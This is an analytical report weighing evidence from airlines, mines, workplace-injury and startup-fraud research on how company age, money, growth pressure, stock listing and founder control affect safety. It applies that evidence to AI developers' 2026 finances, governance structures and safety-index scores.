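A new US airline needs two approvals before its first flight. As GAO explains, the Department of Transportation decides whether the airline has enough money and competent managers who are willing to follow the rules, and the FAA checks its manuals, planes, facilities and staff. The new airlines in these studies had therefore already met a minimum standard, which may be why their first-year incident rate was normal. An AI developer doesn't need a license to train or release a model, so no regulator keeps out the most careless newcomers, and the gap between new and old companies could be larger in AI than among airlines.

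A company's age may also matter less in AI. Established airlines had been flying jets for about twenty years when deregulation began, so they had far more experience with the same product than new airlines did. Google has no such lead over OpenAI in general-purpose AI models. If experience with a particular technology is what prevents the worst accidents, as Rose's results suggest it may be, Google's extra years should help it less than an old airline's do.

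The research on injuries is harder to apply to AI companies. It mostly concerns physical hazards, and the people injured are employees, who have a legal route to compensation and usually know they have been hurt. The people an AI model harms may have no connection to the company, and they may not know which model was responsible. RAND's finding about small sites matters little for a developer with thousands of employees in large offices. Inexperienced workers could also be a danger at AI companies, but a researcher who moves from one AI developer to another brings relevant experience, so the fourfold risk in the first month is a poor estimate of that danger.

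AI also has no agreed definition of an accident and no standard measure of activity for calculating an accident rate. Federal investigators count an airline accident when someone dies or is seriously injured, or when the plane is substantially damaged. Researchers can then divide the total by the number of departures. For AI, dividing by the number of users would make sense for harmful advice from a chatbot, but not for OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A ranking of developers could change depending on which events researchers count and what they divide by.

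Even a good count of incidents might mislead people about the worst risks. New airlines looked ordinary when researchers counted all accidents, but much more dangerous when they counted deaths. An AI developer could have few minor incidents and a high risk of catastrophe.

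## Whether rapid growth or shortage of money reduces safety

A company can neglect safety because it can't afford the staff and equipment, or because it is doing so well that each week of delay costs it a lot of money. People often call both "financial pressure", but new funding should make the first kind of company safer and won't help the second.

In economics, the opportunity cost of safety is what a company loses by slowing down to be safe. Suppose a mine stops work for a day of training, which prevents accidents that would have cost it $120,000. If a day's output is worth $100,000, the training pays for itself. If the price of the metal rises by half, the lost output is worth $150,000, and a mine that cares only about profit will skip the training, even though it is richer than before and the training works just as well.

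### What happened in mines when metal prices rose

The best evidence on the two explanations comes from American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines world prices for 16 mined commodities, such as gold, copper and uranium, with quarterly safety records from 1983 to 2015 for the US mines that produced them.

A well-run mine may be both safer and more profitable, so comparing profitable mines with unprofitable ones would be misleading. Using changes in world mineral prices avoids this problem because no American mine is big enough to affect them, and they often happen for reasons unrelated to mine safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminum abroad and the price fell. American mines producing aluminum ore became less profitable, though their managers and rock had not changed. Gold mines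 were largely unaffected, so they show what would have happened at the aluminum ore mines if the price had not fallen.

In the researchers' model, a mine chooses its output, *q*, and its safety equipment, *E*, to maximize *p* × *q* − *κ* × *A* − *R* × *E*. Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the mine, and *R* is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. When the price rises, the mine digs more, including in more dangerous places, and spends less time on training, both of which cause more accidents. But the mine can also finance equipment more cheaply, so it buys more, which prevents some accidents. The total number of accidents could therefore rise or fall.

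In practice, the mines became more dangerous.

| Measure | Change in the quarter after a 1% price rise |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Number of injuries | +0.14% |
| Injuries per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Violations of safety and health rules | +0.13% |
| Violations involving high negligence by the mine's operator | +0.05% |

At these rates, doubling the price of a metal would raise the injury rate by about 11% and violations by almost 10%.

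Workers who fear dismissal when prices are low may hide their injuries, which could distort the injury figures. But serious injuries, which are harder to hide, also rose with prices. The violations came only from routine inspections, so extra inspections after accidents can't explain the increase in violations.

The figures for injuries and hours don't fit together well, though. If injuries rose by 0.14% and hours by 0.33%, injuries per hour should have fallen. This is probably because many mines had no injuries in a given quarter, and the researchers added a small number to each zero to take logarithms. The estimates are not exact percentages, so the true change in risk per hour is uncertain. The violations are useful supporting evidence, because a mine doesn't automatically break more rules when its staff work longer hours.

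### Giving a mine more cash without raising its price

A higher metal price gives a mine more cash and makes each hour of mining worth more. To separate these effects, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more money to spend on the gold mine. But an hour of gold mining is worth no more than before, so the company has no new reason to rush work there.

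The researchers found 336 mines with such sister mines, belonging to 79 companies. When the prices of the sister mines' metals rose by 1%, a mine's injuries fell by 0.021%. When the price of its own metal rose by 1%, its injuries rose by 0.12%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce had no effect. The drop in injuries was about the same when the sister mines were in other counties, so it probably doesn't come from companies moving workers between nearby mines.

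Extra cash therefore seems to improve safety, but a higher price does more harm by encouraging haste than good by providing cash. A mine probably gets much less money when a sister mine does well than when its own price rises, so the small cash effect doesn't prove that money matters little.

Comparing mines by ownership also supports this interpretation. After a 1% rise in the price of the metal they produced, injuries rose by about 0.16% at mines in multi-mine companies and 0.07% at standalone mines. Mines in multi-mine companies are less likely to be short of cash, so a higher price does less to relieve a shortage and mostly gives them a reason to hurry. The difference is only borderline significant, but it suggests that rich organizations can be more tempted than poorer ones to cut corners when business is good.

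### Debt and cash shortages in other industries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested whether scarce money affected injuries at more than 25,000 workplaces of 2,251 listed US companies between 2002 and 2009. An increase in debt equal to 22% of a company's assets (one standard deviation) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries in one year had no such association with debt in later years, so they probably weren't causing the debt.

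But a fast-growing company may both borrow heavily and have many inexperienced or overworked employees, as Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge. They therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, the table shows the estimated fall in injuries if a company's annual cash flow rose by one standard deviation, or about 15% of its assets.

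| Event | Effect on cash | Implied fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Companies could bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it | 11.9% |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies had more or less to spend on their other businesses | 8.4% |

Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to oil companies, and the companies compared in the crisis test already had different injury trends before the crisis. The percentages also depend on rough estimates of how much cash each event provided or removed. But a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results, so together they are fairly good evidence that lack of money causes injuries.

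A company short of cash may even reject safety measures that would pay for themselves, because it has to pay for them up front and recovers the money only gradually. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many caveats, that each injury costs a company about $99,000 through effects such as lost productivity and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

### Why profits matter most at smaller airlines

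Airlines also had fewer accidents when they were more profitable. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied profits and flying experience at 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. According to Rose's later review, an operating margin five percentage points higher (10% of revenue instead of 5%, for example) was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that some airlines simply had managers who were good at both safety and making money.

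The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. For the smallest group in the study, the estimates imply that a five-point increase in margin would reduce accidents by 10% to 13%. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, but accidents were too rare to establish that the effect differed by size. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had more money to fall back on, or that the FAA may have supervised them more closely. If money was the reason, extra profit may do little to improve safety at a company that already has plenty of money.

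These results seem to conflict with the mining study, which found more injuries when prices were high. Timing may partly explain this. Rose compared profits in one year with accidents in the next, by which time an airline could have spent the money on maintenance and training. The mining study measured effects within a few months, while high prices still gave mines a reason to hurry.

### Rapid growth and inexperienced workers

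Fast growth can also reduce safety by raising the share of newcomers, as we would expect from Penrose's argument, even if a company has enough money and isn't rushing.

Employees with a year's service or less account for nearly two in five injuries reported to one US insurer (Shepherd, 2022, *New Employees at Risk for Workplace Injuries*). In January 2020, only 22% of American workers had been in their jobs for less than a year (Claims Journal, 2022). If the insurer's customers had the same proportion of newcomers, newcomers were injured about 2.3 times as often as longer-serving employees. A company that doubled its staff in a year, so that newcomers rose from 22% to half of the workforce, would have an injury rate about 28% higher even if it took as much care as before. The true effect is smaller if the insurer's customers employ more newcomers than average.

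The mining study provides a more direct test, because mines hire more people when prices rise. After a 1% price rise, injuries rose by 0.15% among workers with less than six months at the mine and by 0.05% among those who had been there longer. The second figure is only borderline significant, but injuries also clearly rose among people with at least three years in the industry. Newcomers therefore explain part of the increase, and haste or neglect probably explains some of the rest. New airlines had a similar record. Their incident rate doubled in the second and third years, when regulators thought their fleets were growing faster than their training.

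Growth might also encourage deliberate rule-breaking. Wang, Xing and Zhang (2023), in *Exploring the linkages between firm misconduct and entrepreneurial growth in China*, investigated whether companies with entrepreneurial growth strategies tend to commit misconduct. But misconduct is much broader than poor safety practice. A bold manager might also choose both rapid growth and rule-breaking, in which case slowing the company down wouldn't reduce the rule-breaking.

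Poor performance can encourage misconduct too. *A matter of time* followed 2,662 listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that they were more likely to commit misconduct the longer they had been underperforming.

### Pressure from the stock market

Even a company with plenty of money can limit what it spends on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which was made because of pressure to cut costs.

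For listed companies, some of that pressure comes from stock market analysts' quarterly profit forecasts. Investors can react sharply when a company falls slightly short. eBay's share price fell by 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, who wrote the post, studied whether companies trying to avoid falling short of forecasts had more injuries.

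Caskey and Ozel examined 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They focused on companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it. The injury rate at these companies was about 12% higher than at the others. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the difference at roughly one injury for every 24 employees instead of one for every 27.

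Within this group, injuries were higher at companies that had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and at those that got more output from each worker. A forecast can therefore make a company act as if it were short of both money and time. The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts, all settings where managers had more reason to think about injuries before the quarter ended.

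If listing makes companies less safe, taking them off the stock market might make them safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines listed companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar workplaces, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the fall probably reflects better safety rather than worse reporting.

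The fall in injuries is striking because buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have increased injuries. The fall was larger at companies that many analysts had followed or whose big shareholders had traded frequently. This fits the idea that the buyouts removed pressure for short-term results, but Cohn and colleagues call that explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed also mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business, both of which are possible at a listed company too.

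Analysts may also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially those with weak internal governance. Managers also discussed safety more often on calls when more analysts took part. A stock market listing can therefore add pressure to cut corners while also bringing in outsiders who might notice if a company does so.

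### Money and time at AI developers in 2026

Lack of money can't explain much neglect of safety at the largest AI developers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, while its computing for safety cost, by a rough upper estimate, just under $600 million a quarter.

Releasing a model late costs far more than safety computing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If that growth rate continued and a delay set all of the growth back by six weeks, the company would lose about $3.8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. That is more than six times the ceiling on its safety computing, even before counting customers who switch permanently to a rival. The estimate is crude, because existing models would keep attracting customers during a delay and some of the lost revenue would have been spent on running the models. But even a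 fifth of the estimated loss would exceed the ceiling.

So the main obstacle to safety at these companies is its opportunity cost, as at a mine with a rich parent company when metal prices are high. Giving them more money would probably do little to make them slow down, but it might help with safety work that can run alongside development, such as hiring security staff or monitoring models in use. We should therefore expect rich developers to be more generous with safety staff and monitoring than with time to test a finished model. But they sometimes accept delays. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

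Smaller developers could be short of money as well as time, as the smaller airlines Rose studied seem to have been. For them, a new funding round might improve safety, as long as investors don't demand faster growth in return.

None of this depends much on a company's age. An older company also loses customers if it releases a model late, and Google and Meta have enough money to pay for safety work. Youth matters mainly because it often comes with fast growth or a shortage of cash.

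A stock market listing probably gives managers more reason to avoid delays. Cutting Anthropic's safety computing by a tenth would save at most $60 million a quarter, which is little for a company of its size. On the same assumptions as before, moving its growth forward by two weeks would add about $1.4 billion of revenue to the next quarter. A manager worried about missing a forecast would therefore gain much more by shortening tests than by cutting the safety budget. Anthropic has been listed only since November, so there is no record yet of how it behaves under this pressure.

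### From mines and factories to research laboratories

The same logic should apply to AI, because testing a finished model before release takes time, just as training miners does. But differences between AI and mining could make the effect stronger or weaker.

Mines bear part of the cost of an injury through wages, insurance and lost work, which is *κ* in the researchers' model. An AI developer may bear much less of the cost of harming strangers, so it has less reason to hold back when speed becomes more valuable. The stock market research suggests that pressure to meet forecasts can also increase harm to outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts released 15% more toxic substances than other companies.

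But a developer can run many tests at once and automate some of them, whereas a miner can't train and dig at the same time.

Metal prices rise and fall, so mine operators have a reason to hurry while prices are high. If demand for AI stays high for years, developers will have time to hire and train more safety staff, and the effect might fade. But Charles and colleagues cite research by David Hummels and others in which a lasting increase in demand for companies' exports also led to more injuries and sickness among the companies' workers.

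It is also unclear whether haste affects disasters as much as it affects ordinary accidents. In Rose's study of airlines, profits had a bigger effect on fatal accidents than on accidents in general. In the mines, a 1% price rise increased severe injuries by only 0.05%, about a third of the percentage increase in all injuries. That gap may be partly due to how the analysis handled quarters with no injuries, which are more common when researchers count only severe ones.

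## Whether founder control leads to more misconduct

High prices and fast growth tempt companies to hurry, but a company may be less likely to give in if somebody can say no to the person in charge. The best evidence on this concerns fraud rather than safety. *Venture Fraud* (2026), by Dyck and three colleagues, searched court records, regulators' announcements and news reports for VC-backed US startups accused of fraud.

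Dyck and colleagues found 614 fraud cases, all at companies founded since 2000. One involved Frank, whose founder, Charlie Javice, told the bank JPMorgan that it had about 4.25 million student users when it had closer to 300,000. JPMorgan agreed to buy Frank for $175 million, and Javice was later sentenced to more than seven years in prison. But 102 of the cases rest on dismissed lawsuits, investigations or news reports, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud. They kept the dismissed suits because judges often dismiss cases on procedural grounds without deciding whether anyone lied.

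Among VC-backed startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were on the list. The share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021, while fraud became less common at companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling at publicly traded companies. Stricter enforcement everywhere would have raised the rate in all three groups, so it probably doesn't explain the increase among startups.

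### Using stock market listings to even out detection

Private companies can hide fraud more easily than listed ones, and VC-backed startups attract more attention than other private companies, so a simple comparison would suffer from the detection problem. Dyck and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing companies that had just listed on the stock market. All of them had to publish the same kinds of reports, and law firms were watching all of them for grounds to sue. The researchers assumed that a fraud suit covering the first two years after listing mostly reflects how the company was run while it was private.

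Of the VC-backed companies, 8.6% faced such a suit, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for industry, listing year, size and growth, the gap narrows to an estimated 4.4 percentage points. That is 54% of the average rate of 8.1% among the companies in this comparison.

Equal scrutiny doesn't guarantee equal detection, though. Shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, so a risky company will attract more suits than a steady one even if both are equally honest. VC-backed companies seem to be riskier. Among the newly listed companies studied in *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?* (Cumming, Hass and colleagues, 2022), 65% of those with VC backing were losing money, compared with 40% of the rest.

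There is little sign that the gap has grown. Dyck and colleagues estimate it at 4.5 points for companies that listed in 2002–2012 and 4.3 points for those that listed in 2013–2023. They suggest that it reflects a recent shift of power from investors to founders, because it is statistically significant only for the later group. But the estimate for the earlier group is less precise because it covers fewer than half as many companies.

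### Fraud and control of the board

The researchers then examined how fraudulent startups differ from other VC-backed ones. They followed 78,852 startups year by year, from founding until a fraud began or the company closed, went public or was acquired. They called a board founder-controlled if founders and other executives held more than half of the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. About half of the boards with known membership met this definition.

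The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that a fraud would begin in a given year, as a percentage of the average chance.

| Feature of the startup | Change in the chance of fraud |
|---|---|
| Founder-controlled board, compared with one that investors controlled or shared | +88% |
| Investors own 10 percentage points more of the company | −22% |
| One more investor | +8.4% |
| Share of investors that aren't independent VC funds is 10 points higher | +8.4% |
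| Valuation 10% higher | +28% |
| Only one founder | +18% |
| Company one year older | No clear change |

A startup's average chance of fraud was only 0.067% a year. If 1,000 startups each ran for ten years, we would expect about seven frauds at the average rate, and founder control would add about six. The proportional effect is also uncertain, because the researchers had no board data for nearly three-quarters of the company-years. If startups with known boards had a higher fraud rate than the rest, the gap between those with and without founder control would be less than 88%.

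Founders' personal traits mattered little, apart from having no co-founder. Education, sex and age had almost no link with fraud, and previous experience of founding companies had only a weak one. Control, ownership and investors together explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as founders' traits did. But fraud is so rare that they still explained only 0.016% of the variation, so an investor couldn't use them to identify which companies will commit fraud.

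The lack of an age effect counts against newness as a cause of fraud, at least among VC-backed startups. High valuations may matter because founders feel pressure to live up to them. But plaintiffs can also win more money from a highly valued company, which could lead to more suits without more fraud.

### What the comparison shows about cause

Dyck and colleagues describe these results as correlations. A founder who intends to cheat may bargain harder for control, and investors may give up board seats at the companies they watch least closely anyway. In either case, founder control would be correlated with fraud without causing it.

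To address this, the researchers compared each startup with itself in other years. The link with founder control became slightly stronger, so lasting differences between companies, such as an unusually dishonest founder, can't explain it. But each fraudulent company's record stops in the year its fraud begins, so anything that tends to increase as a company grows, such as its number of investors, will be at its highest that year even if it has no effect on fraud. Founders usually lose board seats as investors arrive, so this bias should make founder control look less harmful than it is.

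The link also appeared among newly listed VC-backed companies, which all faced similar scrutiny. Companies whose founders had controlled the board in the year before listing were 42% more likely to face a fraud suit, and companies that listed with dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, were 80% more likely to face one.

Funding booms provide another clue, because investors competing to fund startups have to offer founders better terms. Startups that first raised VC money when valuations in their industry were one standard deviation higher were 27% more likely to commit fraud later. But investors also check companies less carefully during a boom, so this result can't isolate the effect of founder control. Together, these results make it fairly likely that founder control causes some fraud, but not that it nearly doubles the rate.

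These findings are about fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Investors were among the victims in 89% of the cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought, while the general public was among the victims in only 6.5% of SEC cases and 22% of criminal cases. The researchers left out misconduct that involved no deception, such as breaches of labor law. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, they argue that fraud can also harm the public, citing Theranos's patients. But most of their cases were more like Frank, where the main victim was a bank.

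Investors also have different interests in fraud and safety. Fraud costs them money, so directors who represent them have a reason to stop it. But investors may gain from haste that endangers strangers, as the VC fund did in the earlier example of a startup deciding whether to spend six months on testing. An investor-controlled board could therefore reduce fraud while doing nothing for safety, or making it worse.

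### Evidence in founders' favor

Pollution is a closer parallel to AI safety failures than investor fraud is, because it mostly harms people outside the company. In *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, Abebe and Acharya (2022) examined companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, between 2009 and 2018. Companies with a founder as chief executive were less likely to commit major environmental violations and committed fewer of them. Abebe and Acharya had expected this, reasoning that founders feel attached to their companies and act as stewards of them. But the link reversed as companies got older, and founder chief executives were then associated with more violations. We would expect the opposite pattern if founders were most dangerous while a company is young.

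Founder-led companies also face fewer lawsuits of other kinds. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, counted suits over matters such as patents, injuries, competition and the environment at US listed companies from 2002 to 2015. In an average year, 19.5% of the companies faced at least one. Founder-led companies were 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points less likely to face one, after adjusting for size, sales growth and share price movements.

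Nishikawa then looked at companies whose founder had handed over to a successor. The chance of a suit was about 5 or 6 percentage points lower before the founder left than afterward. Comparing each company with itself removes many differences between companies, but a company is always older after its founder leaves. Founders may also leave when they see trouble coming, in which case their successors would face suits over the founders' decisions.

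Cumming and colleagues found evidence that favors VC investors over founders. They studied 694 US companies that listed between 2002 and 2018 and counted "material weaknesses", which are flaws in financial controls that could let a major accounting error go unnoticed. VC-backed companies reported an average of 1.47 in their first two years after listing, compared with 2.06 at other companies. The difference remained when the researchers matched VC-backed companies with similar companies that had no VC backing.

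Managers report these weaknesses themselves, so a low count can mean either that controls are good or that managers didn't look hard for problems. Cumming and colleagues tested how informative the reports were by checking whether companies later had to correct their accounts. Corrections followed a reported weakness more often at VC-backed companies, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more credible reporting. But the same pattern would appear if those companies reported only their worst problems. The study also excluded companies acquired within three years of listing.

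Regulators seem more suspicious of founders than shareholders are. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023) found that listed companies with a founder as chief executive were 18% more likely than average to face a secret SEC investigation, even though their shareholders sued them less often. *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that the SEC is investigating about 10% of listed companies in an average year, so the rate for founder-led companies would be about 12%.

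An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing. Bai and colleagues think the SEC is mainly screening founders because of their power, overconfidence and appetite for risk. The SEC was more likely to investigate companies whose founders were more visible, so fame may explain some of the difference. The same companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation, which suggests that the SEC's extra attention doesn't reflect more fraud.

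### Why the results differ

These researchers may have reached different results because they counted different things. Nishikawa deliberately left out securities fraud suits, which are a large part of what Dyck and colleagues counted. A founder might exaggerate to investors but take care not to pollute a river, because exaggeration helps the company grow while pollution damages something the founder is proud of. That would be encouraging for safety at founder-led companies. But it can't explain why Bai and colleagues found fewer shareholder suits at these companies, since such suits often allege fraud.

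Another reason could be that listed companies have auditors, analysts and disclosure rules to restrain a founder, while private ones have little besides the board. This explanation fits most of the results. But companies under founder control before listing still faced more fraud suits afterward, and the extra votes in dual-class shares keep a founder powerful after the company lists.

It also matters whether a founder controls the board or only holds the top job. A chief executive whom independent directors can dismiss has less power than one who picks the directors, but the studies that favor founders looked only at who was chief executive. Another of Nishikawa's essays suggests that the difference matters. Among S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2014, those with a founder as chief executive had more volatile share prices if the founder also chaired the board, but not clearly otherwise. This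 is only weak support, because volatility measures financial risk rather than misconduct, and Bai and colleagues found less of it at founder-led companies.

Looking only at companies that survive could make founders seem better than they are. Suppose founders control 100 startups, of which 10 cheat, and investors control another 100, of which 5 cheat. Nobody can stop the cheating founders who control their companies, so 8 of those 10 companies collapse before listing. At the investor-controlled companies, directors replace 4 of the 5 cheating founders in time to save the business, and the fifth company collapses. The directors also replace 45 honest founders for ordinary reasons.

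| Chief executive at listing | Companies | Companies with past cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 142 | 2 (1.4%) |
| Hired manager | 49 | 4 (8.2%) |

In this example, founder control doubled the rate of cheating, yet among listed companies, those led by founders appear to cheat about one-sixth as often as the others. The numbers are invented, but the process is realistic, because directors do replace founders who get into trouble. Comparing chief executives at listed companies could therefore give the wrong answer about founder control, even if every figure is accurate.

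Differences in what counts as misconduct, who controls the board and which companies survive can together explain most of the disagreement. There is fairly good evidence that unchecked founders commit more fraud at startups, but much weaker evidence that they take less care of the public. The one study here that looked at harm to outsiders found that founders did better until their companies grew old.

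### Who can overrule whom at the main AI developers

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and runs it. In 2025 he owned about 13% of its shares but had about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore elect or remove any director, even if every other shareholder votes against him.

Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before the two companies merged in February 2026, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. The merger gave xAI a parent company with its own business to protect, but no boss who could overrule Musk.

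Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. They have to agree to use that majority, and they have left the job of chief executive to a non-founder, Sundar Pichai. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, so Alphabet can overrule them.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. It owned only about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Sam Altman, the co-founder who runs OpenAI, has a seat on the board but no controlling stake.

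A board can have the legal power to dismiss a founder and still be unable to keep him out. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, and nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A founder with loyal employees may therefore be almost as hard to remove as one with a majority of the votes.

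Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. Buyers get one vote per share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Founder LLC holds a single special share, which gives its seven members 50.1% of the votes. The members are chief executive Dario Amodei and six other co-founders.

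The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. They may need the protection, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will be asking investors for patience in its first years on the stock market while it spends billions of dollars.

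But the founders' majority covers only general shareholder matters. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Because directors hire and fire the chief executive, those the trust elects could dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected.

None of the five companies seems to have a founder-controlled board under Dyck and colleagues' definition, because people who are neither founders nor executives hold most of the seats. This classification reveals little about who is in charge, as the next table shows.

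| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Founder-controlled board under the definition | Founders hold most ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, if they agree | No | Yes, jointly |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No | No |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most of them | No, unless the trust picks founders or executives | Yes, jointly |

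The definition suits ordinary startups, where most shares carry one vote and a director who represents investors doesn't depend on the founder for the seat. But an outside director at Meta keeps the seat only as long as Zuckerberg wants. The finding about dual-class shares is therefore more relevant to the largest developers than the finding about board seats, and it applies most clearly to Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet.

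Even so, these percentages can't be used to predict how the five companies will behave, because the startups in the research were very different from them. The average startup was worth $23 million and had a board of three or four people.

The number of founders who share control may also matter, since startups with a single founder had somewhat more fraud. Musk and Zuckerberg can each act alone, while Page and Brin have to agree, and Anthropic's seven founders share a single block of votes. Someone who worries about safety can object more effectively as one of seven founders than as an employee of a sole founder, although co-founders may think alike.

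Anthropic's arrangement depends on whether shareholders can weaken the trust. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its members' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts toward the supermajority, the founders can block any attempt by investors to weaken the trust, but they would need other shareholders' support to weaken it themselves.

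## How AI developers of different ages compare on safety

Older AI developers score somewhat better than younger ones in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, but the difference comes entirely from three companies founded in 2023. Among the other six, the older ones tend to do worse.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, with an F worth 0 and an A worth 4.

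| Developer | Founded | Rank by age | Score | Rank by score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 6 | 2.66 | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 4 | 2.28 | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1 | 1.32 | 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 2 | 0.87 | 6 | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 8 | 0.65 | 7 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 | No |
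| Mistral | 2023 | 8 | 0.33 | 9 | No |

The three youngest companies share the last three places by age, so each gets the average rank of 8.

### How strongly age and score are related

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences between each company's two ranks add up to 56, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 56) / (9 × 80), or about 0.53.

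With nine companies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant. If age and score were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.53 in either direction would turn up about one time in seven.

The result also depends heavily on which companies we include and how we date them.

| Companies included | Rank correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.53 | 0.70 |
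| All nine, dating Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and xAI from their parents' founding | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| All except Anthropic | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| All except DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| All except the three founded in 2023 | −0.54 | 0.89 |
| Only the five that answered the survey | −0.40 | 1.00 |

None of these correlations is significant, so the table can't show that age helps or hurts. But it does show that the result is sensitive to which companies are included, especially DeepSeek and Mistral. The Institute included Mistral, the only European company, because it wanted at least one company from each of three continents. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. If the index had covered only companies at the frontier, we might have seen no relationship.

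The three companies that are about three years old all got an F, but among the six older companies, age makes no visible difference. This could fit the research on new businesses, which found that the problems of being new are worst in the first few years. But Anthropic already had a C+ in the December 2025 index, when it was four, so a company evidently doesn't need long to do better than an F.

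Comparing companies in similar circumstances also gives little support to the idea that age matters. Alibaba Cloud is ten years older than Z.ai and belongs to a much larger group, but their scores differ by only 0.01 points. The Institute thinks both companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Anthropic and xAI are both American, were run by their founders from the start and are only two years apart in age, but their scores differ by 2.01 points, which is most of the range from best to worst.

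Anthropic ranks first, as we would expect if founding a company for safety makes a lasting difference. But it is only one company, and its grade is still a C+.

### Whether young developers lag in ordinary processes

If young developers lag because they are new, they should lag most in ordinary corporate processes and least in work that was new to every developer. We can check this by correlating developers' ages with their grades in each domain.

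| Domain | Rank correlation with age | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 0.52 | B |
| Information sharing | 0.50 | B+ |
| Current harms | 0.42 | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 0.40 | B- |
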